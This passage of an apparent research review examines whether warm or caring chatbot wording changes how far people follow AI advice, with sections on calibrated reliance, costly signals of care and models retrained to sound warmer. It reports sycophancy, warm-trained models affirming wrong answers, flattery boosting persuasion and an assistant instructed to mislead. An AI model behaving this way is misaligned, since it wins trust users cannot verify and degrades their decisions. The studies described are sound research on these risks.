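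Even so, supportive wording didn't appear to make people more willing to follow low-risk advice, and if anything it may have made them less willing. In Su's analysis, its estimated effect at low risk was a gain of 0.04 points through affective trust, which could be chance, and a loss of 0.22 points through trust in competence. The level of risk didn't detectably change how much the wording affected either kind of trust.

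The two styles differed in more than warmth. The supportive replies were several times as long, and in the mask scenario the supportive chatbot mentioned chronic illness while the precise one did not. Participants hardly noticed the intended difference, rating the two styles 5.69 and 5.36 for supportiveness (p = 0.054). Anna was a student in the low-risk scenarios and over 60 in the high-risk ones, so her age changed along with the risk.

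*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao that also suggests warmth matters less when the stakes are higher. In the experiment, 447 people in China chatted about stress with either a warm chatbot or a formal, logical one, which then responded to a moral dilemma. When the dilemma involved harm but no risk of death, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they credited the formal one with more moral judgement and concern, particularly if it accepted harm to one person to save others.

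Zhang and Zhao measured only ratings of the chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show whose advice people would have taken. Across the whole experiment, making the chatbot warmer didn't by itself lead people to rate it as having more moral feeling.

These results seem to conflict with White's work on human advisers, in which benevolence mattered more when a decision was emotionally difficult. But a risky decision isn't always emotionally difficult. Securing an online account can be urgent without being upsetting, whereas the patient's choice about surgery is both risky and upsetting. None of these chatbot experiments varied risk and emotional difficulty separately.

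### Friendly chats compared with forms

The best evidence that a friendlier system changes decisions comes from *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020). A robo-adviser is a program that recommends investments. In four studies, private investors answered the same questions about their finances and attitude to risk, either on an ordinary web form or in a chat. In most of the chats, the adviser used emoticons and replied to answers with phrases such as "Great, thanks!"

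In the third study, 154 investors received an unsuitable recommendation. Cautious investors were offered a portfolio with a lot of shares, and bold investors were offered one with very few. After the chat, 73.4% accepted the recommendation, compared with 40.0% after the form. The gap was similar for cautious and bold investors.

The second study used suitable portfolios and an investment game, in which one of the 309 participants could win real money. People put 63% of their play money into the recommended portfolio after the chat and 56% after the form.

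In the fourth study, 259 investors read that the ideal share of actively managed funds was 30%. The robo-adviser then recommended a larger share, even though this would raise annual fees. Investors chose 42% on average after the chat and 33% after the form. A warning that the system might serve the company's interests made no detectable difference. Telling investors about the bank's interest also had little effect in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

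These effects are large, but a warm tone is only one possible cause. The chat asked its questions one at a time, responded to the answers and took almost twice as long as the form (288 seconds versus 162). Investors might have thought the robo-adviser understood their finances better, and followed its advice because it seemed more competent. Hildebrand and Bergner didn't measure how competent it seemed.

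Only their first study, with 307 investors, separated the effect of friendly remarks from that of the chat format. It measured the investors' attitudes on scales from 1 to 7, but not their decisions.

| System | Affective trust in the adviser | Benevolence of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| Chat without friendly remarks or emoticons | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| Chat with friendly remarks and emoticons | 4.37 | 4.03 |

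Investors rated how much the company seemed to care about them by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as that it "seems very concerned about my welfare". The chat format raised this benevolence rating by 0.53 points. Friendly remarks and emoticons added another 0.28, which could be due to chance. They clearly raised affective trust, but the measure of that trust included a statement that the system had a "warm and caring attitude", which combines warmth with care.

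*Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of how people rely on language models, kept the substance of what the models said closer to constant. A model's warmth affected when people relied on the same expressions of certainty or uncertainty. The researchers discuss the "cost of greetings" and warn that it is easy to change how competent a model seems, with significant consequences for reliance. A greeting might therefore influence people by making the model seem more competent, without convincing them that it cares.

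According to Yazan and colleagues, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) also found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. An extroverted adviser may seem livelier or more confident as well as warmer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of warmth either.

### The gap between attitudes and decisions

The studies differ in so many ways that their results may be compatible.

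| Study | What differed | Whether people perceived more warmth or care | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis | More warmth; care not measured | None for the participant | Decision: no detectable effect |
| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Praise, emojis and friendly phrases | More warmth; care not measured | Very small | Answer: more agreement when the chatbot was wrong |
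| Oleksa | Expressions of care and sympathy | No | Imagined moral dilemmas | Weight of advice: no detectable effect |
| Su | Sympathy, questions and length | More affective trust | Imagined, low or high | Intention: no detectable gain through affective trust |
| Zhang and Zhao | Warm or formal conversation | Depended on the severity of the dilemma | Imagined, low or high | Attitudes only |
| Hildebrand and Bergner, first study | Chat format and friendly remarks, separately | More affective trust from both; more perceived care clearly only from the format | No investment decision | Attitudes only |
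| Hildebrand and Bergner, later studies | Friendly chat or form | More affective trust and perceived care | Mostly imagined, with a possible prize in one study | Decision: large effect |

Warm wording can improve people's attitudes to an AI adviser, but the experiments that isolate it show little effect on decisions. There may be no effect, or one too small for these experiments to detect. Hildebrand and Bergner's figures allow a rough estimate of how small such an effect might be.

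In their first study, friendly remarks and emoticons raised affective trust by 0.47 points. In their third, investors were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept the recommendation for each extra point of affective trust. If trust caused that increase, and the same relationship held elsewhere, friendly remarks would raise acceptance by about 5 percentage points, for example from 50% to 55%. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The flood experiment had 291 people who first approved the budget, and Oleksa's warm and formal groups had 74 people in total.

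The same calculation suggests that affective trust explains only part of the effect of the chat format. In the third study, investors who used the chat reported 1.54 points more affective trust than those who used the form. They were also 33 percentage points more likely to accept unsuitable advice, and the difference in trust would account for about 15 of those points. The rest would have to come from something else, such as the impression that the robo-adviser had considered their answers carefully. Even 15 points may be an overestimate, because deciding to accept the advice might have led people to report more trust.

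### Explanations that researchers have and haven't tested

The stakes are one possible reason for the disagreement. Su and Zhang and Zhao varied them, but measured only intentions and ratings. No experiment of this kind has yet both varied the stakes and recorded how often people followed a warm adviser.

Uncertainty could also explain why warmth increased agreement in the quiz, where sources conflicted, and seemed to influence Oleksa's less confident participants. But neither experiment varied how uncertain people were. Researchers could do so by giving the same people easy and hard questions, or by telling some of them that their first answer was probably right.

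Neutral assistants may already be warm enough, which would explain why a warm chatbot has little advantage over a neutral one but a friendly chat has a large advantage over a form. To test this, researchers would need to add a deliberately cold assistant, as Oleksa recommends. If people followed the neutral and warm assistants equally but the cold one less, that would suggest a little warmth is enough. As with human advisers, though, people might be reacting against unkindness rather than responding to care.

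Yazan and colleagues suggest that the negative effect in the flood experiment may have arisen because praise looked like an attempt to persuade, or because emojis seemed unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk. They say the emoji explanation is untested, and they didn't ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative. They also checked whether the length or readability of the answers could explain the results. The warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones, but they were easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the estimated effect of warmth without personalisation shrank from −0.150 to −0.096 and was no longer significant. Because the warm wording itself made the answers easier to read, the effects of warmth and readability can't be separated in this analysis.

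The kind of warmth may also matter. Praise for every question is weak evidence of care. A chatbot that remembered that the patient lives alone and asked who would help her after the operation would be more convincing. Yazan and colleagues recommend testing this more responsive warmth, but keeping the substance of the advice constant would be harder because a chatbot that asks better questions may also give better advice.

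## Calibrated reliance: following good advice and rejecting bad

If a patient is more likely to follow a chatbot's advice because she believes it cares about her, the belief helps her when the advice is good and harms her when it is bad. She needs calibrated reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. A person can make both errors with the same adviser.

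### Following more advice or choosing it better

Suppose someone asks an adviser 100 yes-or-no questions. She follows 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. When she rejects wrong advice, she gets the right answer, because there are only two options. Now suppose a cue of care, such as a sentence saying that the adviser wants the best for her, raises both percentages by 10 points.

If the adviser is right on 70 questions, her score rises from 56 + 15 = 71 to 63 + 12 = 75. If it is right on only 30, her score falls from 24 + 35 = 59 to 27 + 28 = 55. The last column of the table shows her score if she instead became better at telling good advice from bad, following 90% of the right advice and only 40% of the wrong.

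| Questions the adviser gets right | Her score without the cue | With the cue | If she told good advice from bad better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 71 | 75 | 81 |
| 50 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 30 | 59 | 55 | 69 |

Better judgement helps her with every adviser, while the cue helps only if the adviser is accurate enough. The cue may be unrelated to accuracy, since a company can add the same sentence to a good chatbot or a bad one. In the middle row, her score doesn't change, although she follows 30 pieces of wrong advice instead of 25. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers who measure only performance can miss a shift like this.

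An adviser can be right more than half the time and still be less accurate than the person asking. Suppose a woman would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, her adviser gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 questions, and she is right on 24 of those. If a cue makes her switch to the adviser's answer 10 percentage points more often when they disagree, she gains 1.4 right answers and loses 2.4. The accuracy formula in *Beyond AI advice* gives the general rule that following more advice helps when the adviser is more accurate than the advice-taker and hurts when it is less accurate.

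Assuming that the cue raises both percentages equally also overstates its benefit. In signal detection theory, a person follows advice that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. If the cue only lowers that threshold, and she follows 60% of the wrong advice instead of 50%, she will follow about 86% of the right advice, not 90%, because she was already following most of it. Her score then rises only from 71 to 72 with the adviser who is right on 70 questions, and falls from 59 to 54 with the one who is right on 30.

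AI explanations seem to have worked in much the same way in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding them improved people's decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, but there was no sign that they helped people spot mistakes. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations' effect on following advice didn't detectably depend on whether the advice was right.

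Following the wrong advice can hurt people's decisions more than following advice too often. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two losses by imagining an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as a real person does but chooses the best cases for doing so. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this did little harm. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm, and a cue that only raised or lowered their trust in the AI would not have fixed this.

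### Measuring it

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten of the studies checked only whether the final decision was right, so they also counted correct answers that people already had before getting the AI's advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use the first answer as well:

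relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer / cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer / cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

The scores for following good advice and rejecting bad advice both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If a cue that the adviser cares raised the first from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowered the second from 0.7 to 0.6, people would have become more willing to follow advice, whether good or bad. If it raised both, they would have become better at choosing which advice to follow.

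To use these measures, a study of perceived care needs questions with known answers, a first answer from each person, and advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong when it differs from that answer. People must also differ in whether they believe the adviser cares, while the advice stays the same. Yazan and colleagues' quiz included right and wrong advice, but it varied the chatbot's warmth rather than whether people thought the chatbot cared.

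Such a study also needs many questions, because only disagreements give usable answers. At the example's rate of 38 disagreements per 100 questions, a six-question quiz would give about two per person.

The measures don't suit every kind of advice because, as Park and colleagues point out, personal and moral advice may have no objectively correct answer. Researchers could score whether the patient accepts a true complication rate, but not whether she was right to have the operation.

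Even where there is a correct answer, a bad result doesn't prove that someone was unwise to follow the advice. If a surgeon is right 95% of the time and his patient has no way to check, she should follow his advice, even though it will sometimes be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it.

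### Learning from experience whether an adviser is any good

If people could learn an adviser's quality by using the adviser, they might not need to guess it from the adviser's apparent motives. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer.

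The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer.

| Participants | Told the right answers after each conversation? | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
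|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, unsure of their last answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students, unsure of their last answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 420 students, sure of their last answer | Yes, for a random half | 67% | 21% |
| The same experiment | No, for the other half | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows also included people whose assistant had been right half the time. The last two rows give percentages for people who had conversations, though others in that experiment saw only a one-line hint.

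With feedback, people learned to follow the good assistant more than the bad one. Without it, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference (38% versus 48%, a gap that could be due to chance). Some participants noticed the mistakes. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. The first time participants disagreed with their adviser, before it had a track record, 83% of those with an AI adviser switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser. In the last conversation, 90% switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, and 55% to that of an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due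 to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers mostly starts high and is then lost, although an exploratory comparison suggests that a perfect record raised it somewhat.

People were also poor at judging why an assistant was wrong. Those who had used the always-wrong assistant in the first experiment rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. If an assistant seemed to care, people might give it the benefit of the doubt and treat deliberate deception as error. Nobody has tested that, but pleasing people may make an AI more persuasive. In the experiments, when an AI's opening message flattered the participant, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

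Across the experiments, already being sure of the right answer protected people from bad advice. When people were 90% confident in their first answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The gap was only about one point when they were 50% confident, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure.

Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations, so people with more at stake or more practice may learn better. People may also learn better when the advice is a number. As Jones and colleagues note, Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people could judge advisers' estimates of historical dates without feedback. A date of 1450 for the United States constitution is obviously wrong, but a chatbot can make a wrong yes-or-no answer sound plausible.

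Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, gave people the more ordinary task of planning events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. They offered them a plan from ChatGPT from which they had secretly removed important steps. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the plan, and they chose to see it for 81% of events. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive ChatGPT's plans for two events or to work alone.

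| Study | Share of a model plan's steps that people included, with and without AI advice | Share of plans or steps that restored what the researchers had removed, with and without AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| People chose whether to see the advice | 55% and 27% | 15% and 30% |
| Researchers assigned the advice | 56% and 44% | 18% and 25% |

The advice made plans more complete, but people who saw it were less likely to think of what it left out. In the second study, those who received advice became more confident in the AI's help with that event, without any outside evidence of its quality. This wasn't unreasonable, since the advice improved their plans, but they had no way to notice the gaps. The extra confidence was no longer detectable at a later event. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also made people more confident in themselves, but average self-confidence after planning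 was the same in both groups (p = 0.999).

### What helps people judge advice

Feedback on accuracy has the clearest support, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive it. But it teaches people which adviser to trust rather than which piece of advice. In their third experiment, the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Of the people who had received feedback showing its perfect record until then, 67% accepted that answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Feedback is also scarce where people most want advice. For example, a patient who has a knee operation never learns how her knee would have done without it.

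An adviser could instead say how sure it is of each answer. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right. It marks 60 of its 100 answers as sure, and 58 of those are right. Someone who follows only those 60 answers, and gets 70% of the other 40 questions right on her own, will score 58 + 28 = 86. If she always followed a more accurate AI that got 80 right but never signalled doubt, she would score 80. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions in this way.

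The benefit depends on whether the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They used 63% of the verdicts when the AI reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty. But the researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was equally often right at both levels, so paying attention to its certainty couldn't help. Raees and Papangelis list one study in which showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance.

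Showing the underlying evidence looks more promising. In the same fact-checking experiment, everyone could open the documents behind each verdict, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't show how much of that gap they produced. People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less (correlation of −0.29). If perceived care raises trust, it might therefore discourage checking, although warmth had no detectable effect on checking in Yazan and colleagues' quiz.

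Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. A person can check an AI's claim that a maze has a way out by following the path it draws, but can't check its prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend from a list of the factors it considered. In the five experiments they found where people could verify the answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. None of the 24 other comparisons they list clearly showed explanations achieving this. A link to a trial's complication rates would let the patient check the chatbot's advice, but a moving paragraph about why the chatbot worries for her would not.

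The last remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list a study in which cognitive forcing helped. But in an experiment on predicting re-arrests that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's were not clearly more accurate than those who saw it immediately. Jones and colleagues' participants all gave a first answer too, and most of those who were unsure of it still abandoned it. Answering first does let people see that they disagree with the adviser, which may help if they then ask why.

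### The cost of trusting too little

These remedies mostly guard against overreliance, but people also lose out by ignoring good advice. They typically give it a weight of about 0.3, so a sign that the adviser cares might correct this underreliance rather than cause overreliance.

The formula for average squared error shows how much is at stake. If the advice-taker's own error variance is 100, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 has these effects:

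| Adviser's typical error | Average squared error at a weight of 0.3 | At a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the advice-taker's | 51 | 40 |
| The same | 58 | 52 |
| Twice the advice-taker's | 85 | 100 |

A cue that the adviser cares helps when the adviser is at least as good as the person asking, but it cancels the entire benefit of asking when the adviser's errors are twice as large. Haran and Weisel found the same pattern when advisers showed trust in people.

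So the reply is a good one when people discount advice from an adviser who is at least as accurate as they are. That describes many human advisers, and it may describe AI on factual questions, where current systems often have far more information than the person asking. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that people would have done better by always following the AI.

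But people don't always discount AI advice. Jones and colleagues' participants accepted most of what a chatbot told them from the first conversation, so a caring manner had little discounting to offset. Oleksa's participants gave a chatbot's advice little weight, but their moral dilemmas had no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether they gave it too little. People also often consult a chatbot before forming an opinion, so they have no first answer of their own to favour.

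A cue that the adviser cares would do more good if it appeared only when someone was about to dismiss sound advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a similar idea by having an AI offer supporting explanations when the user's trust is low. To time expressions of care this way, a chatbot would need to estimate both how much the user trusts it and how likely its advice is to be right.

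## Warmth produced to win trust

A company may give a chatbot a caring manner so that people will trust it or use it more. If the company has no matching concern for users and the chatbot's advice is no better, the warmth is manufactured. The argument for worrying about it runs as follows:

1. Warm cues make people believe that an adviser cares about them.
2. People who believe this follow the adviser's advice more.
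3. A company can produce the cues without making its chatbot care about anyone or give more accurate advice.
4. So a company can get people to follow its chatbot's advice more without giving them a good reason to.

There is strong evidence that companies can produce warmth without accuracy, and retraining a model to sound warmer may even make it less accurate. There is good evidence that people feel cared for by an AI that agrees with them, but less evidence that friendly wording alone has this effect. The evidence is weakest that feeling cared for leads people to follow advice. In the short-term experiments on tone, friendly wording improved attitudes more reliably than it changed decisions.

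### Why cheap signs of care carry no information

As with a published statement of values, how much a caring manner tells people depends on who can produce it. Suppose the patient with the bad knee consults a clinic's chatbot. Half of the clinics in her city put patients first, and the other half mainly want to sell operations. Any clinic can have its chatbot tell her "Your wellbeing matters to us". The sentence costs nothing and attracts patients, so every clinic adds it. After reading it, the probability that this clinic puts patients first is

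(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

This is what she thought before, so she has learned nothing.

Now suppose the chatbot tells her that she doesn't need the operation yet. An operation earns a clinic £2,000. A clinic that treats people well expects honest advice to bring in £3,000 of later business, because its patients come back and recommend it. A clinic that sells unnecessary operations sees few of its patients again, so it expects only £500. Telling her to wait leaves the good clinic £1,000 better off and the bad one £1,500 worse off. If 60% of the good clinics' chatbots would tell a patient like her to wait, and only 10% of the others would, the probability that her clinic puts patients first rises to

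(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because a bad clinic would lose more than it gained by faking it. She would learn nothing from an advertising campaign that both kinds of clinic could equally afford, however expensive it was.

She can interpret the signal only if she knows what the clinic stands to gain. The investors in Greubel's experiment couldn't, because they didn't know which fund paid the bonus. The signal is also better evidence of the clinic's incentives than of its care, since a clinic might be honest purely for the repeat business. Its advice would then be as accurate as if it cared, but only while the incentive lasts.

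Unwelcome truths from a chatbot can be evidence of care if people tend to leave chatbots that disagree with them, because the company risks losing users. But a company could fake this evidence by making its chatbot blunt about small matters and agreeable about large ones, so disagreement is the strongest evidence when it concerns something the user cares about.

Agreement has the same weakness as a kind phrase. If an AI would support whatever the patient believed, its support is no evidence that she is right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a rational person can become very sure of a belief this way, if they assume that the AI's examples reflect the world when they were selected to fit the belief. They also had people look for a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Over three rounds with an ordinary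 GPT model, participants' confidence in their answers rose by an average of 5.4 points.

### Models retrained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training a model to be warmer changes its answers. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told OpenAI's GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. They analysed more than 400,000 answers in total.

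| Questions about | Rise in errors after warm training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from between 4% and 35% in the original models, depending on the test. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or harder versions of the questions.

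The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, uses the question of whether coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. A frightened patient may therefore get worse answers from a warm model than a calm patient would, although the experiment tested sadness rather than fear.

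In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm the wrong answer, and made 11 percentage points more errors. But they made about 7 points more errors even when the user suggested no answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

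These errors would do harm even if warmth had no effect on how much people follow advice. In the earlier example, someone follows 80% of right advice on yes-or-no questions and 50% of wrong advice. If the adviser gets 80 of 100 questions right, she scores 74, with 64 from following right advice and 10 from rejecting wrong advice. If warm training reduces the adviser's score to 73 and she treats the advice as before, she scores about 72. If the warmth also made her follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, she would score 76.5. That is more than she scored with the original adviser, but less than the 80 she would score with an equally persuasive adviser that still got 80 right.

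### Whether warmth caused the errors

Training a model on new material can damage it regardless of the material's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore retrained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

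Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They retrained three small models on the same kind of conversations and added a control that the earlier study lacked, in which the replies kept their original tone. Neutral retraining lowered accuracy about as much as warm retraining did. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points on general knowledge and 5 points on medical questions with either kind of retraining. On common misconceptions, it fell by 7 points after neutral retraining and 6 after warm.

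Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and small models may lose more from any retraining. They also used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim's team. They tested the models on medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim's team let the models answer in their own words, which leaves more room to soften or avoid an unwelcome answer. To settle this, someone would have to retrain large models on unaltered, warm and cold replies and ask all of them open questions.

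The argument about manufactured warmth depends little on which team is right. It requires only that a company can add warmth without improving the advice, and nobody found that retraining models to be warmer generally made them more accurate.

### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

An AI can also seem caring by taking the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed users' views, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Both ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, so they differed mainly in agreement rather than friendly wording.

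In one of their five studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support, defined as understanding and care, than the others rated theirs. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ. Agreement can therefore make people feel cared for without making the advice seem more informative. Feeling cared for is not quite the same, though, as believing that the AI wants things to go well for you.

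The main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants in four groups. One group had a sycophantic AI, one a neutral AI, one an AI that challenged their views, and one no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on topics that the researchers chose because approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, they rated how inclined they were to ask the AI for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family.

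People still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (p = 0.034). The difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks.

Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, because someone who feels understood will probably also find a conversation helpful. Certainty did not explain the difference, and the sycophantic group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group. The researchers randomly assigned which AI people used but not how people felt, so they can't be sure that feeling understood was the cause. But the result suggests that people can come to prefer an adviser for reasons unrelated to whether it has settled their question.

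Participants in both groups also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The feeling grew faster in the group that used the sycophantic AI. Companion apps often do remember past conversations, which might strengthen the effect.

The sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. This is the closest these studies come to showing that people follow an adviser more because they feel cared for. But the two groups got different advice. The sycophantic AI tended to endorse what people already wanted to do, and people more readily intend to follow such advice. Its advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. To separate the effect of feeling cared for from the effect of the advice itself, researchers would need a sycophantic AI that first won people's affection and then advised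 them to do something they didn't want to do.

An agreeable AI may also make people less likely to get a second opinion. In another study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). A patient who feels this way might not mention her plans to the retired nurse who would have spotted a mistake. The three-week experiment found no detectable fall in the time people spent with others, but they were slightly less satisfied with that time.

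### Agreeable advice that still changes people's minds

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured decisions instead of intentions, and their results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with another person. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic, or didn't chat with an AI.

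The ordinary AI was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but on average it still moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82% predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

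This is probably because even an agreeable AI mentions things people hadn't thought of. In these tasks, the more sycophantic version largely lost this benefit, and people's choices were about as far apart as with no AI, but not detectably more extreme. Personal conflicts may be different, because people have more reason to want approval for ending a friendship than for choosing an investment.

The two teams' findings about what people want also seem to conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Perhaps people like roughly the amount of agreement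 that chatbots already offer. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a larger amount, while Ibrahim's team had removed the approving remarks from the neutral AI's replies. If so, companies have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic, but they may lose users by making them much less so. Disagreement could then be an informative signal, because a company would risk losing users by allowing it.

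### What can be said for warmth

A warm manner might lead people to good advice they would otherwise have missed. For example, a patient who is ashamed that she gave up her exercises may not consult a cold system. A sign of goodwill can also improve decisions when the adviser is well informed, as it did in Haran and Weisel's experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made more accurate decisions with a somewhat flattering AI than with no AI.

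This is a good defence of warmth only if the adviser is accurate. None of these studies measured how many people sought good advice only because the adviser was warm, so nobody can yet compare that benefit with the errors that warm training may cause.

Another reply is that developers can train for warmth and accuracy together. Shi and colleagues tried this with 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. One version of the training set used a warm tone throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where users wanted agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

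With this more suitable material, even the uniformly warm models stayed within 3 percentage points of their original accuracy on general knowledge, medicine and misconceptions. But this may be partly because they became less warm than the models in the first experiment. The empathy score of Meta's Llama model on counselling questions rose by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 in that experiment.

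The uniformly warm models also became less honest under pressure. On a test of whether a model, when pushed, contradicts what it says at other times, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 percentage points. With matched tones, one model's score rose by 20 points and the others fell by 8 and 6. So even if a developer keeps a warm model's knowledge intact, the model may be more likely to say things it would otherwise deny.

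Sycophancy was harder to remove. After training with matched tones, Llama did not agree with the user in about 10% of test cases, up from 4%. All the models in this experiment were small, so larger and newer models may do better.

### What developers can change

The most useful change may be to test models on messages in which people are sad or suggest a wrong answer. In the warm-training study, models that did well on standard tests still made more mistakes on these messages, which a developer who asks only plain exam questions would miss. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together during training, and including examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

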